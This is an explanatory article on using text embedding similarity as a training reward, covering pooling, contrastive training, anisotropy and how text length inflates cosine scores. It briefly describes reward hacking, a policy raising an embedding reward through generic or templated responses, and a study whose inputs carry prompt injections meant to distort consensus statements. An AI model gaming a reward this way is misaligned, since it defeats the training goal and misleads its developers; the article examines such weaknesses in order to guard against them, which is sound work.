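# Text embedding models as reward signals: how length and unrelated content distort similarity scores

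## How a text becomes a vector and a vector becomes a reward

A text embedding model is a neural network that converts a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The vector is called the text's embedding, and the network is called an encoder. To measure how alike two texts are, people usually take the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. OpenAI lists search, clustering, recommendation, anomaly detection and classification among the common uses of embedding models.

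Researchers now also use the cosine as a reward for training text generators. An encoder compares the generator's output with another text, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This use requires a more reliable score than search does. A search engine only sorts existing texts, whereas training keeps changing the generator's output in whatever way raises the cosine, even if the text gets no better. The cosine can rise without any improvement because unrelated texts often score well above zero, longer texts tend to score higher against almost everything, and some changes of meaning barely affect the score.

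### From tokens to one vector

To encode the sentence "The cat sleeps", a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many encoders put a special marker in front. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table it learned in training. A stack of layers revises these vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into every token's vector, so by the last layer the vector for "sleeps" contains some information about the cat. *E5-large*, by the developer intfloat, describes an English encoder with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector.

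The layers leave one vector per token, and the encoder has to reduce them to one vector per text. This step is pooling. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that vectors have three numbers and that the last layer gives these:

| Token | Final vector |
|---|---|
| start marker | (3, 1, 1) |
| The | (0, 1, 2) |
| cat | (4, 0, 2) |
| sleeps | (1, 2, 3) |

Average pooling adds the four vectors and divides by four, which gives (2, 1, 2). First-token pooling keeps only the marker's vector, (3, 1, 1), and last-token pooling keeps only the last token's vector, (1, 2, 3).

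The choice depends partly on how the network reads. In models of the BERT type (BERT is a Google language model from 2018), every token can draw on the whole text, so the marker at the front can summarise all of it. Models built to generate text read from left to right, so only the last token has access to all the others. *Reducing Representational Interference in Retrieval Embeddings with Trainable Prefix Tokens* (2026) accordingly pairs first-token pooling with two-way models and last-token pooling with left-to-right ones. This pairing is not universal, and *Neurograf v1* (2026), which turns a small Romanian text generator into an embedding model, averages over all the tokens. The search company Perplexity retrained a left-to-right model to read both ways, which improved retrieval by about one percentage point, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity open-sources embedding models that match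 Google and Alibaba*.

The last step scales the vector to length 1. The vector (2, 1, 2) has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and dividing by 3 gives roughly (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). Say that "A kitten naps" comes out of pooling as (2, 2, 1), also of length 3. The cosine is then the sum of the products, divided by the two lengths:

(2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

If "The court adjourned" is embedded as (-1, 2, 2), its cosine with the cat sentence is 4/9, or about 0.44. When vectors are scaled to length 1, their dot product equals their cosine, so no division is needed.

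The length of a text considerably affects the cosine because it changes the direction of the vector. Averaging divides out the number of tokens and scaling divides out the vector's magnitude, but neither corrects for this change in direction.

### Contrastive training and its temperature

A network trained only to predict words does not place paraphrases close enough together to be useful. Embedding models learn to do this from pairs of matching texts. Günther, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe a typical three-stage recipe in *JINA EMBEDDINGS 2*. They first trained a BERT-type network to fill in hidden words, masking 30% of the tokens. They then trained it on pairs from about 40 data sources, including titles matched with abstracts. In the third stage, they added 15 hard negatives for each query, which are passages that a retrieval model rates as similar to the query but that answer it less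 well.

The training on pairs is contrastive: it pulls the two members of a pair together and pushes other texts away. For a query q with its matching text p, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{s(q,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{i} e^{s(q,p_i)/\tau}}$$

where s is the cosine and the sum runs over all the target texts in the batch, the match included. The other texts cost nothing to find, since each is simply the partner of some other query. The loss is small when the match takes nearly the whole of the sum.

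The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss depends on the difference between two cosines. Günther and colleagues found that 0.05 worked well. At that temperature, a match that scores 0.05 above a competitor outweighs it by a factor of e, about 2.7. At 0.01, the same lead gives a factor of e⁵, about 148. With a low temperature, an encoder can therefore reach a low loss even if all its cosines fall within a narrow range.

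The loss also does not fix where that band lies. Adding the same constant to every cosine in the formula multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the fraction does not change. For example, a match at 0.5 with competitors at 0.2 and 0.1 gives the same loss as a match at 0.9 with competitors at 0.6 and 0.5. This training teaches the encoder which texts should score higher than others, but not that unrelated texts should score 0 or that 0.7 should mean "fairly similar".

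intfloat, the developer of E5-large, puts the model's scores at around 0.7 to 1.0, attributes this to a temperature of 0.01, and advises users to look at the order of scores, not their absolute values. *bge base en*, the public description of another popular encoder, gives a range of about 0.6 to 1 for the same temperature and states that a score above 0.5 does not indicate similarity. In a user's test in the Hugging Face forum thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, the random letters "ajkshdk" and the word "here" scored 0.82. Developers knowingly accepted these narrow ranges, and the E5 developer reports in another thread, *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, that lower temperatures improved ranking in preliminary experiments.

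The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity depending on the encoder. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six encoders on 1,379 pairs of short texts that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations to the human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) under one encoder and 0.189 under another. A cut-off at 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with the strictest encoder and 84.5% with the most lenient. Tacheny then fitted an increasing function from cosine to human rating for each encoder. This reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to below 0.08, so most of the disagreement came from differences in scale. Nearly all of the texts were single sentences, so the result needs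 further testing before it can be applied to long documents.

### The reward loop

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and is updated to get higher rewards. The text generator being trained is called the policy. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, describes an embedding reward that is close to the simplest possible. A stronger model writes a reference text for each prompt in advance, and the policy, a small GPT-2 model, writes its own output to the same prompt. A frozen encoder embeds both texts, and the reward is their cosine, with negative values set to zero and the result raised to a chosen power. With a power of 2, the cosine of 0.89 from the example above becomes a reward of 0.79, while 0.44 becomes 0.20, which widens the gap between a good output and a middling one.

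The training algorithm then turns rewards into changes of the policy. Plashchinsky uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second network learns to predict the reward, and the policy learns from the difference between reward and prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. As Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, write it, each output's advantage is

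$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Take four outputs with rewards of 0.84, 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72. The mean is 0.78, the standard deviation about 0.045, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, -0.45 and -1.34. The update makes the first two outputs more likely and the last two less likely.

This formula partly solves the problem with the scale of cosines, because the advantages would stay the same if the encoder scored every output 0.3 lower. An encoder that gives high scores even to unrelated texts therefore does no harm for that reason alone. But the division also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.786, 0.782, 0.778 and 0.774 give the same four advantages as before, although the best and worst now differ by only 0.012. When the outputs in a group are nearly equal in quality, a slight bias in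 the score, such as one towards longer outputs, can determine which of them the policy learns from.

GRPO also limits each policy update in two ways. The full objective, given in *Think Natively* (2025), multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1, which removes the incentive to move further in a single update. It then subtracts a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities over possible outputs are from another's.

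The effect of this KL penalty depends on which model the policy is compared with. Li and colleagues measure the divergence from a fixed reference model, so the penalty grows as the policy drifts further from it. Plashchinsky measures it between successive policies, with a coefficient that starts at 0.00005, and omits the clipping. This setup slows each step but never pulls the policy back to its starting point, so a long run of small steps can take it arbitrarily far away.

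Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. Plashchinsky warns that generic or templated responses can score well on embedding similarity while failing other requirements. A KL penalty discourages drift toward such responses, but it penalizes real improvements at the same rate because it measures only distance from the reference model.

### What the output is compared with

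An embedding reward compares the policy's output with a second text, and the choice of that text determines what the policy learns to do. Most published examples, including Plashchinsky's, use a reference text. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) rewards a model for explanations close in meaning to a reference explanation. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) aims to teach a model a language that has little training data, without tying the model to the exact wording of the references. It sets the reward to zero for similarities up to a threshold and rescales those above it to the range from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.6, a cosine of 0.8 would earn 0.5. The threshold has to suit the encoder, because encoders differ widely in where their scores fall.

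Comparing an output with its own prompt rewards staying on topic. The closest published case is *UniMo* (2026), which trains a model to generate human movements rather than text from a caption. Two encoders map the movement and the caption to vectors in a shared space, and the cosine between those vectors is part of the reward.

In a rewriting task, the second text is the original or a trusted version of it, and the model is rewarded for preserving meaning. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies this to statements that summarize a group's consensus. Some of the inputs contain prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to distort the result, and the reward compares the statement written with the injection to the one written without it. The formula also subtracts similarity to the average of 3,000 ordinary statements, so that a statement gets little reward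 for sounding like a typical consensus statement.

The same score rewards diversity when its sign is reversed. OpenAI lists diversity measurement among the uses of embeddings, and a trainer can turn that measurement into a reward by subtracting an output's average cosine with the other outputs for the same prompt. A high cosine then lowers the reward, so any bias in the encoder shifts the reward in the opposite direction from when similarity is rewarded.

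### Why people choose it

Low cost is one reason to use embedding similarity as a reward. OpenAI prices its smaller embedding model at about 62,500 pages per dollar, at 800 tokens per page, so scoring 100,000 one-page outputs costs about $1.60, or a little over $10 with the larger model.

The cosine score also gives partial credit. Plashchinsky compared it with a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. The binary reward stayed near zero because the small policy almost never produced an exact match. When every output in a group scores zero, the policy has nothing to learn from, whereas the cosine score still distinguishes a near miss from nonsense.

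Finally, an embedding reward needs no ratings because it can use an off-the-shelf encoder. Li and colleagues needed about 19,000 examples with human or model ratings to train their own small scoring model. They thought the ratings were worthwhile because, they argue, for long answers, scores based on word overlap or embedding similarity to a reference correlate poorly with what people prefer.

### Embedding models in 2026

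Encoders differ a good deal in their context window, the largest number of tokens they read.

| Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|
| E5-large | 512 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3 (small and large) | 8,192 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 8,192 |
| Voyage 4 family | 32,000 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 32,768 |
| Cohere Embed 5 | 128,000 |
| Harrier 27B | 131,072 |

The figure for Google's model comes from Google's announcement, *Gemini Embedding 2*. Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* documentation dates the general release to 22 April 2026. MongoDB's *Text Embeddings* page covers the Voyage models, and Cohere's *Embed 5* announcement is dated 30 September 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Harrier are open models that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* reports 32,000 tokens in its text but reproduces a ranking that gives 131,072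 for the largest version.

Many encoders cut off text beyond their window, so that text cannot affect the reward. With E5-large, nothing a policy writes after the first 512 tokens changes the score. An encoder with a large window may still not have been trained much on long texts. Günther and colleagues built theirs to read 8,192 tokens, but in the first stage of training they used only the first 512 tokens of each document.

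## Why unrelated texts score well above zero

An encoder's embeddings tend to lean towards a common direction, which raises the cosine of every pair of texts, including unrelated ones. Researchers call this tendency anisotropy. If an encoder spread its embeddings evenly, unrelated texts would score close to 0, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles. An encoder's baseline similarity is the average cosine between unrelated texts, and it ranges from about 0.1 to 0.8 among popular encoders.

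### The shared part of every vector

Two unrelated texts might have the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Both vectors contain the shared part (2, 0, 0), plus a part specific to each text, (0, 1, 0) for the first and (0, 0, 1) for the second. The specific parts are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But the full vectors have a dot product of 4 and a length of √5 each, so their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8.

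The same split works for any collection of embeddings of length 1. Let m be the average embedding of the collection and r whatever is left of a text's embedding after subtracting m. For two texts x and y,

$$\cos(x,y) = m \cdot m + m \cdot r_x + m \cdot r_y + r_x \cdot r_y$$

The remainders average to zero over the collection, so across many pairs the last three terms nearly cancel. The baseline similarity is then m · m, the squared length of the average embedding. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive the exact relation for n texts with an average pairwise cosine of S:

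$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{1 + (n-1)S}{n}$$

For a thousand texts, the squared length and S differ by at most about 0.001 when S is positive.

The shared part also compresses the range of scores. Suppose all remainders are equally long and at right angles to m. If b is the baseline and c is the cosine between two remainders, the full cosine is b + (1 - b)c. With a baseline of 0.8, two texts whose specific parts have nothing in common score 0.8, and two texts with c = 0.5 score 0.9. With a baseline of 0.2, the same pairs score 0.2 and 0.6. Real embeddings only roughly fit these assumptions. Texts closer to the average have a larger m · r and score somewhat higher against everything.

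### Where the shared direction comes from

Researchers first described the problem for words. A network that generates text keeps a vector for every word in its vocabulary. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) examined these vectors in an English-to-German translation network. Almost all pairs had a positive cosine, whereas vectors from Word2Vec, an older method, pointed in all directions.

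Their explanation is that each training step pulls the vector of the correct next word towards the network's current internal state and pushes all other word vectors away from it. Even "is" makes up only about 1% of the text, so any given word is nearly always among those pushed away. Rare words therefore receive almost the same pushes and end up close together. The researchers prove that the vector of a word that never occurs drifts off without limit if some direction points away from all the internal states at once, and they argue that layer normalization, a standard component of these networks, makes this condition likely. When they added a penalty on the average cosine between word vectors, translation improved by about one point on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

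Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied the vectors that BERT, GPT-2 and an earlier model, ELMo, give to words in context. The average cosine similarity between randomly sampled words was above zero in nearly every layer. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that a similarity score must be compared with this baseline. If random words average 0.99, two occurrences of the same word with a score of 0.95 are less alike than random words are on average.

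Texts embedded by averaging word vectors have the same problem, because the average of vectors that all contain m also contains m. Parupudi (2026) embedded whole sentences with GPT-2, which had not been trained for similarity, and found an average cosine of 0.996 between random pairs (*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*).

Contrastive training counteracts this by pushing non-matching texts apart. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites several studies in which contrastive training spread the vectors more evenly and improved the embeddings. But the contrastive loss depends only on differences between cosines, so it spreads the vectors less strongly once matching pairs score far enough above non-matching ones.

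The temperature affects how far apart training pushes unrelated texts. With a baseline of 0.8, a match whose specific part is closer by 0.5 leads its competitor by only 0.1 in the full cosine. At a temperature of 0.01, the match still outweighs the competitor by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, so shrinking the shared part would barely lower the loss. At 0.05 the factor is only e², about 7, and shrinking the shared part would lower the loss considerably. This is consistent with intfloat's explanation that E5-large's scores are high because its temperature is low. Gao, Xu and colleagues also list temperature as a possible cause of the differences between encoders, along with training data, pooling and normalization. They compared finished encoders that differ in several of these respects at once, so their measurements cannot show how much each one contributes.

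### Baseline similarity by encoder

Gao, Xu and colleagues measure how concentrated an encoder's vectors are by their mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, averaged over all pairs of texts. They split five English corpora into sentences and embedded every sentence with five encoders. The mean distance settled at around 0.2 for e5-large, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.8 for all-mpnet. The table lists average cosines, which are 1 minus the mean distance.

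| Corpus | gte-large | e5-large | bge-large | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | all-mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Short factual essays | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

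The average score depends much more on the encoder than on the corpus. On the same Wikipedia sentences, averages range from 0.10 to 0.74 across encoders, while no encoder's average changes by more than about 0.2 between corpora. These figures slightly overstate the baseline for unrelated texts because some pairs in any corpus are related.

An encoder with a high baseline can still perform well. Gao, Xu and colleagues state that encoders with very different distances perform about equally well in practice. They give no benchmark scores for this, but Tacheny's comparison of six encoders also suggests it.

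### Similarity that is real but unwanted

Part of the baseline similarity comes from features the texts share. Two sentences on different matters may have the same language, register, broad subject or template, and an encoder that detects this is working correctly. But these features are usually irrelevant to what a reward should measure. If a policy has to write a scientific abstract that matches a reference, any scientific abstract will share some of these features with the reference.

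Comparing corpora gives some idea of the size of this effect. Under all-mpnet, pairs of sentences from Wikipedia have an average cosine similarity of 0.10, while pairs from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* average 0.25. Gao, Xu and colleagues say that novels score higher than broader collections because a novel keeps returning to the same characters and themes, whereas Wikipedia covers many subjects.

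With e5-large, the same change of corpus raises the average by only 0.06, from 0.71 to 0.77, but e5-large's scores also span a much narrower range. From Wikipedia to *Alice*, the mean distance falls by 21% for e5-large, 17% for all-mpnet, 23% for both gte-large and OpenAI's model, and only 9% for bge-large. A small absolute difference in an encoder with a narrow range of scores can therefore reflect as much shared content as a large difference in an encoder with a wide range.

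It is unclear how much of this comes from subject and how much from style, because the corpora differ in subject, register and format at once. Every corpus was also in English, so all the figures include any similarity that comes from sharing a language.

In reinforcement learning, this kind of similarity is probably higher than in any of these corpora. All outputs in a GRPO group answer the same prompt, usually in the same language and often in the same format, so they would share a good deal with the reference text even if none of them got the content right.

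### Does anisotropy do harm?

Crowded vectors seem likely to be harder to tell apart, and *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* lists studies in which spreading them more evenly improved similarity ratings and retrieval. It also cites Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), who point out that a more even spread does not necessarily help clustering. Good clusters are tight groups with gaps between them, and vectors that fill all directions evenly leave no gaps. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno (2022) questioned whether anisotropy is what keeps BERT's embeddings from capturing meaning, and Gao, Xu and colleagues cite their work as a warning against judging an encoder by how concentrated its vectors are.

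Part of the disagreement arises because "anisotropy" refers to two different conditions. One is the shared part m, which adds nearly the same amount to every cosine and so mostly preserves the order of scores. The other is that texts differ far more along one direction than along any other. Even if that direction has little to do with meaning, a text's position along it can largely determine its cosines, which changes the order of scores.

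Parupudi's experiment helps separate the two. It covers 19 encoders, 19 formulas for comparing vectors and seven datasets of short texts with human labels. For each encoder, Parupudi calculated what share of the total variance lies in the most variable coordinate. Variance is the spread around the average, so the size of m does not affect it. Nine encoders had a share above 1%, and Parupudi calls these crowded. The other ten were well spread.

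On the well-spread encoders, cosine scores had an average rank correlation of 0.602 with the human labels, and the best alternative formula raised it by only 0.001. On the crowded encoders, the correlation was 0.324, and the best alternative raised it by 0.055. The formulas that helped either compare the rank order of the coordinates or add up absolute differences, which prevents one huge coordinate from dominating the score.

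The variance share predicted the size of this gain with a correlation of 0.95, against 0.69 for the average cosine between random pairs. GPT-2, an extreme case, accounts for much of that difference. When Parupudi removed the ten strongest directions from the crowded encoders, the correlation for cosine rose from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions changed very little. This supports the idea that dominant directions cause the damage.

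E5-large belongs to the well-spread group. Unrelated sentences score around 0.75 with it, yet no simple alternative ranks pairs noticeably better than cosine. The crowded group consists almost entirely of plain language models, so the risk is greatest for anyone who takes embeddings straight from a text generator to avoid training an encoder. The exception is E5-Mistral, which is crowded despite contrastive training. Measuring an encoder's variance is therefore safer than inferring it from its training.

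Parupudi did not test long documents, so these results may not hold for them. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that concentration did damage retrieval when it came from mixing different subjects in one text.

### Are cosine values arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study recommender systems that give every user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Training fixes the dot products between users and items, but may leave the cosines between items undetermined.

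If two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1), their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged, because the two changes cancel in each dot product. But the items are now (3, 1) and (3, -1), with a cosine of 0.8. Dividing the items' first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the users' by 3 would instead give a cosine of -0.8. The model makes identical predictions in all three cases, so there is no way to determine from its accuracy which cosine is right.

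Steck and colleagues prove that this freedom exists when such models are trained with a penalty on only the product of the user and item matrices, which is a common method. If the training penalizes each matrix separately, the cosines are unique but not guaranteed to measure similarity well. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, different scalings produced very different patterns of similarity from the same data.

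The proof covers only linear models. The paper predicts similar or worse problems in deep networks but does not show them. One of its suggested remedies is to train on the cosine itself, which contrastive text encoders already do. Bouhsine (2026) therefore argues, in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, that the objection does not apply to them. If all vectors must have length 1 during training, stretching one coordinate would give some of them the wrong length, except in contrived arrangements. More directly, the contrastive loss is computed from cosines, so a rescaling that changed how much higher matches score than their competitors would also change the loss. Bouhsine concedes that scaling the vectors to length 1 only after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already altered their directions.

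Bouhsine is right about the stretching, but goes too far in concluding that the scores of such encoders reflect genuine semantic relationships. Even with normalization, the contrastive loss does not fix the overall level of the cosines. Replacing the cosine with straight-line distance does not help, because for vectors of length 1 the squared distance equals 2(1 - cosine), so both measures rank pairs by similarity in the same order.

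### Rankings and thresholds

The order of a well-spread contrastive encoder's scores can be informative even when their absolute values are not. A high baseline is therefore a problem for a fixed cut-off but not for GRPO, which compares scores within a group.

Under e5-large, an average pair of Wikipedia sentences scores 0.71, so the thresholded reward from the previous section, with its cut-off at 0.6, would give the pair about 0.27 despite the sentences having almost nothing in common. Under all-mpnet, the same pair would score 0.10 and receive no reward, but many good paraphrases might also fall below the cut-off. Raising the cosine to a power, as Plashchinsky does, has a similar problem, since squaring turns 0.71 into 0.50 and 0.10 into 0.01. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward only after the reward formula has applied its cut-off or power, so the subtraction cannot undo the effect.

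Even with a single encoder, a cut-off chosen for one kind of text may not suit another. With all-mpnet, the average similarity score is two and a half times as high for *Alice* as for Wikipedia, and it rises further as the texts get longer.

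## How much similarity rises with length

The average cosine similarity between unrelated texts usually rises with their length, by anywhere from almost nothing to several tenths, depending on the encoder and the kind of text. This increase can make unrelated documents look like a match, yet embedding-based search engines often rank long relevant documents too low.

### Sentences, abstracts and longer blocks

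Jina AI measured this effect using CISI, a collection of 1,460 library science abstracts. It embedded the abstracts with its jina-embeddings-v3 model and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. It then did the same for the 6,331 sentences in the abstracts and for 146 blocks of ten abstracts each. Few pairs in such a collection are closely related, so the average at each length is close to the baseline similarity. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

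| Texts compared | Average length (words) | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Pairs above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 27.5 | 0.254 | 0.116 | about 2% |
| A sentence and an abstract | 27.5 and 119 | 0.276 | 0.119 | about 3% |
| Two abstracts | 119 | 0.343 | 0.116 | about 9% |
| Two blocks of ten abstracts | about 1,190 | 0.658 | 0.09 | about 96% |

A cut-off of 0.5 would reject nearly all the sentence pairs and accept nearly all the block pairs, although the encoder and the subject matter are the same. Jina AI suggests that the blocks might need a cut-off as high as 0.9, which would reject many good matches between shorter texts.

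An embedding reward usually compares outputs of varying length with a reference of fixed length, so the pairs of a sentence and an abstract are especially informative. Replacing a sentence with an abstract raises the average score by 0.022 when the other text is a sentence and by 0.067 when it is an abstract. Lengthening one text therefore raises the score less than lengthening both, and raises it more when the reference is long.

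The figure for the blocks probably overstates the effect for ordinary 1,200-word documents. Each block mixes ten abstracts from the same field, so any two blocks are likely to share some subjects. An ordinary document would also change subject less often, and Gao and colleagues found that changes of meaning within a text bring embeddings closer together more than length does.

Jina AI also tested whether the effect disappears in a search mode, where the encoder embeds queries and documents differently. It embedded every abstract once as a query and once as a document, then compared the two sets. The average cosine between different abstracts fell from 0.343 to 0.200, and the average between sentences fell from 0.254 to 0.124. The gap between abstracts and sentences fell only slightly, from 0.089 to 0.076, and it grew relative to the scores. The average for abstracts was 35% above the average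 for sentences in the ordinary mode and 61% above it in the search mode.

### The same comments at different lengths

In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) kept the writers and topics constant by cutting the same texts to different lengths. They took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words from two political forums on Reddit and embedded only the first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words of each. Of their three encoders, BGE-base and all-mpnet-base were trained contrastively, while DeBERTa-v3, a BERT-type network, was not trained for similarity.

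Under DeBERTa, the average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 words. BGE's rose from 0.452 to 0.612. Mpnet's stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and did not rise steadily. BGE's increase is the largest in absolute terms, but DeBERTa's average started much closer to the maximum of 1. The average distance between comments (1 minus the cosine) shrank by two-thirds under DeBERTa and by 29% under BGE.

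Comments that were naturally short or long showed the same pattern. With DeBERTa, random pairs of comments under 15 words had an average similarity of 0.879, while pairs over 120 words averaged 0.970. Longer comments also tended to have embeddings closer to the average direction of the whole collection. This closeness correlated with the logarithm of comment length at 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE.

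Liu and Shu got different results when they repeated the test on answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. DeBERTa's average again rose, from 0.902 at 10 words to 0.955 for the full answers. But BGE's stayed nearly flat, and mpnet's fell as the answers grew to about 40 words. Contrastive training therefore does not always protect a model from the length effect, and a test on one kind of text may not predict the result on another.

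Differences in length between the two texts may also affect plain language models. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compares versions of the same content in different languages and finds that the ratio of their lengths accounts for 72% of the variation in cosine similarity for code under CodeLlama-7B, and for 23% to 33% for translated sentences under Mistral-7B.

Even a small length effect can produce a false finding. In an earlier study of the Reddit forums, Liu used DeBERTa and concluded that conservatives' comments became more alike after December 2022. The average length of those comments had fallen from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off. Because DeBERTa gives shorter comments lower scores, average similarity also fell and then levelled off. Liu's statistical model projected the earlier decline in similarity past 2022, so the flat stretch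 looked like a rise of 0.0081 above the trend.

To check this explanation, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any user, year or topic. These random comments reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals. On Stack Exchange, the average answer grew from 103 to 109 words on one technical forum and from 95 to 110 on another after ChatGPT's release. DeBERTa's average similarity jumped on both forums, but random answers of matching lengths produced a larger jump.

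A shift of less than 0.01 matters in a study that averages over thousands of comments. It could also matter in GRPO when the outputs in a group score nearly the same.

### Longer documents

Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on longer texts, using three encoders built from large language models. The table gives the average cosine similarity between texts in each of three length ranges: up to 1,000, 1,000 to 2,000, and 2,000 to 3,000, probably in tokens. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are question-answering datasets, and LongAlpaca contains long instructions for language models.

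| Encoder | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | LongAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 0.39, 0.42, 0.45 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.59 | 0.76, 0.90, 0.89 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.32, 0.47, 0.59 | 0.48, 0.59, 0.69 | 0.48, 0.65, 0.68 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.75, 0.77, 0.78 | 0.75, 0.81, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.87, 0.87 |

In all nine cases, the longest texts have a higher average similarity than the shortest, by 0.03 to 0.27. NV-Embed-v2 shows the largest increase in every collection, although it starts from the lowest average. The increase is sometimes uneven, and on LongAlpaca nearly all of it occurs between the shortest and middle groups. Each group contains different texts, so differences in subject or format may explain part of the rise.

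Encoders can also become less useful as texts get longer. Zhou and colleagues used BGE's embeddings to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 75.6% for reviews under 100 tokens but only 59.0% for reviews of 400 to 500 tokens, where guessing would achieve 50%. They argue that the embeddings of long reviews lie nearer the centre of the collection, and therefore nearer the boundary between positive and negative. Consistent with this, the classifier's confidence and accuracy both fell as texts got longer on Amazon product reviews.

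Longer reviews may also be harder to classify. A reviewer with more space can praise the acting and criticize the plot, which would make any classifier less certain. The drop in accuracy therefore does not show how much harm the length effect itself causes.

### Why short documents can still rank higher

In several experiments, search engines returned too few long documents. This can happen even if longer texts score higher against almost everything, because adding unrelated content to a document can raise its score against unrelated queries while lowering its score against the query it answers.

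Suppose three unrelated sentences have the vectors A = (2, 1, 0, 0), B = (2, 0, 1, 0) and C = (2, 0, 0, 1). Any two of them have a cosine of 0.80. If an encoder averages sentence vectors, a document containing A and B has the vector (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Adding B to a document that contained only A therefore raises its cosine with the query C from 0.80 to 0.84, but lowers its cosine with the query A from 1 to 0.95.

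Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested the effect of document length with 250 questions about facts in Wikipedia articles. One question asks which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to. The short document is a single sentence identifying "Lost Verizon" as an episode of *The Simpsons*. The long document adds the rest of the article after that sentence, leaving out anything that repeats the answer or the name in the question. The encoders scored the short document significantly higher on average, even though both contain the answer.

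Fayyaz and colleagues then tested several weaknesses of search models at once. They put four unrelated sentences before the sentence with the answer and four after it, and compared this document with a short one that repeated the name in the question but did not answer it. Each of the eight models chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Even ReasonIR-8B, which is much larger than most of the others, did so only 8.0% of the time. Because the test changes length, repetition and the position of the answer together, we can't tell from it how much of the failure is due to length.

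The formula for comparing vectors also affects which documents a search returns. *BEIR* (2021) compares two encoders with the same architecture and training, except that one used the cosine and the other used the dot product without scaling the vectors to length 1. On every test collection, the cosine encoder favored shorter documents than the dot-product encoder did. Longer documents tend to produce vectors of greater magnitude, which can raise a dot product but not a cosine.

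The dot-product encoder scored 15.3 points higher than the other encoder on a collection of COVID-19 research, where it mostly returned publications with an abstract, but it did worse on most other collections. A bias towards long or short documents can improve search results if the relevant documents happen to be that length.

The dot product does not always favor longer texts. Fayyaz and colleagues scored documents with dot products, and the scores fell as the documents got longer. The added text was all irrelevant, whereas a longer document in an ordinary collection may contain more relevant information.

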